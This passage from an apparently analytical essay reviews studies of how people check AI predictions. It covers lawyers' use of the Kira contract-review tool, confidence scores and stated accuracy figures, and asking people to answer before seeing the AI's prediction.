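The researchers also showed participants a prototype that keeps the whole text but prints less important words in grey. Of the 14 who compared it with AI summaries, ten preferred it, mostly because they could still see the words in grey. Others distrusted it. Lawyers worried about missing small words such as "at least", or the difference between "must" and "may". One participant would use it only after a full reading, at least until she trusted it, while another was glad it could replace the first reading.

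Their concerns also apply to highlighting, because a lawyer who reads only the coloured words can miss the qualification that makes a prediction wrong. But the interviewees only reported what they do or would do, and nobody counted the errors they caught.

*Dancing with the AI Devil* (Mikhail, Roegiest and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how checking changes with experience. The researchers interviewed nine users of Kira, a program that finds clauses in contracts. Three of the four researchers worked for the company that makes Kira. The abstract describes all nine users as legal professionals, but only five had a legal background.

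These users trained Kira by marking examples of the clauses they wanted. Kira then listed the passages it had found correctly, the ones it had missed and the ones it had selected by mistake. All nine users checked the mistaken selections for small differences from the passages they had wanted. Many also looked for what distinguished the missed passages from the ones Kira had found. One user kept a written list of which scanned documents worked and which didn't.

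At first, users often marked more text than they would have for a human colleague, to give Kira more context. With experience, they learned when this made Kira select too much. This is good evidence that professionals can learn a program's weaknesses by studying many errors, as the objection to verification implies. They didn't need highlighted features, because they could compare Kira's selections with their own.

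As users came to trust Kira, they let it guide their corrections. They had trouble understanding its accuracy scores but found them comforting, and one compared a score to a student's grade. Another user made spot checks to avoid relying on the program too much, but Mikhail and colleagues don't report how many spot checks users made or what they found. Spot checks are better for estimating how often a program fails than for catching each failure. A lawyer who rereads a random 10% of the contracts will miss about 90% of the errors if they are spread evenly.

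### Confidence scores, accuracy figures and answering first

Better ways to choose which predictions to check may be more useful than explanations. In the beer and book review experiments, the AI was wrong about eight of the 50 reviews. Bansal and colleagues split each set in half by the AI's confidence and found seven of the eight errors in the less confident half. Premise 4 requires an explanation to look different when the prediction is wrong, and the AI's confidence usually did.

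A person could use this without any highlighting. If she accepted the AI's 25 most confident answers, she would get 24 right. If she judged the other 25 herself with an accuracy of 82%, she would get about 20.5 more right. Her total would be 44.5 out of 50, or 89%, the same as the average for people who saw confidence scores on the beer reviews. (Reviews that are hard for the AI may be hard for her too, so she might do somewhat worse.)

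If she relied on the classifier's confidence scores, she would still accept the one error it made confidently. The original scores also didn't match how often the classifier was right, so the researchers had to correct them using texts with known answers. That correction may not hold for unfamiliar texts, such as a disputed medieval letter.

Telling people how accurate a classifier is can also make them trust it too much. Lai and Tan found that people judged hotel reviews best (74.6% correct) when they saw the prediction and the classifier's true accuracy of 87%. But people followed the predictions more often than they did without an accuracy figure even when the researchers falsely stated an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. When the researchers added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about ten percentage points, roughly to the level without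 a figure.

Another option is to show the case for both answers. Bansal and colleagues did this when the AI was less confident, and explained only the AI's answer when it was more confident. People agreed with the AI's uncertain answers less often, as intended, but they still had to work out which answer was right, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Another option is to highlight the evidence without showing the prediction. On hotel reviews, this raised accuracy slightly above chance. On the toxic comments, it led people to underestimate toxicity more often (in 35.3% of judgements, compared with 27.6% without help) and overestimate it less often (13.3% compared with 17.9%). Carton and colleagues' classifier tends to highlight nothing when it classifies a comment as harmless, so participants probably took a lack of highlights as a sign that the comment was harmless.

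Asking people for their own answer first might keep them from anchoring on the AI's. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this directly, but their law-school questions came closer than their reviews did, because the AI's answer appeared in a separate panel instead of on the text. With the law-school questions, people more often described using the AI to check an answer they had already reached. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the layout may not be the reason. Bansal and colleagues also cite experiments by Green and Chen in which showing people the AI's prediction after they had given a first answer improved their decisions, but not beyond the performance of the AI alone.

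Answering before seeing the prediction doesn't make explanations informative either. In the policing study, everyone chose an area before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the explanations still didn't improve their decisions. Answering first also takes longer, since the person does the whole task before getting any help. A moderator who spends 18 seconds on each post would lose most of the time that the program was meant to save. A philologist would lose almost no time, because she has usually studied the disputed letter for years before she runs a classifier on it.
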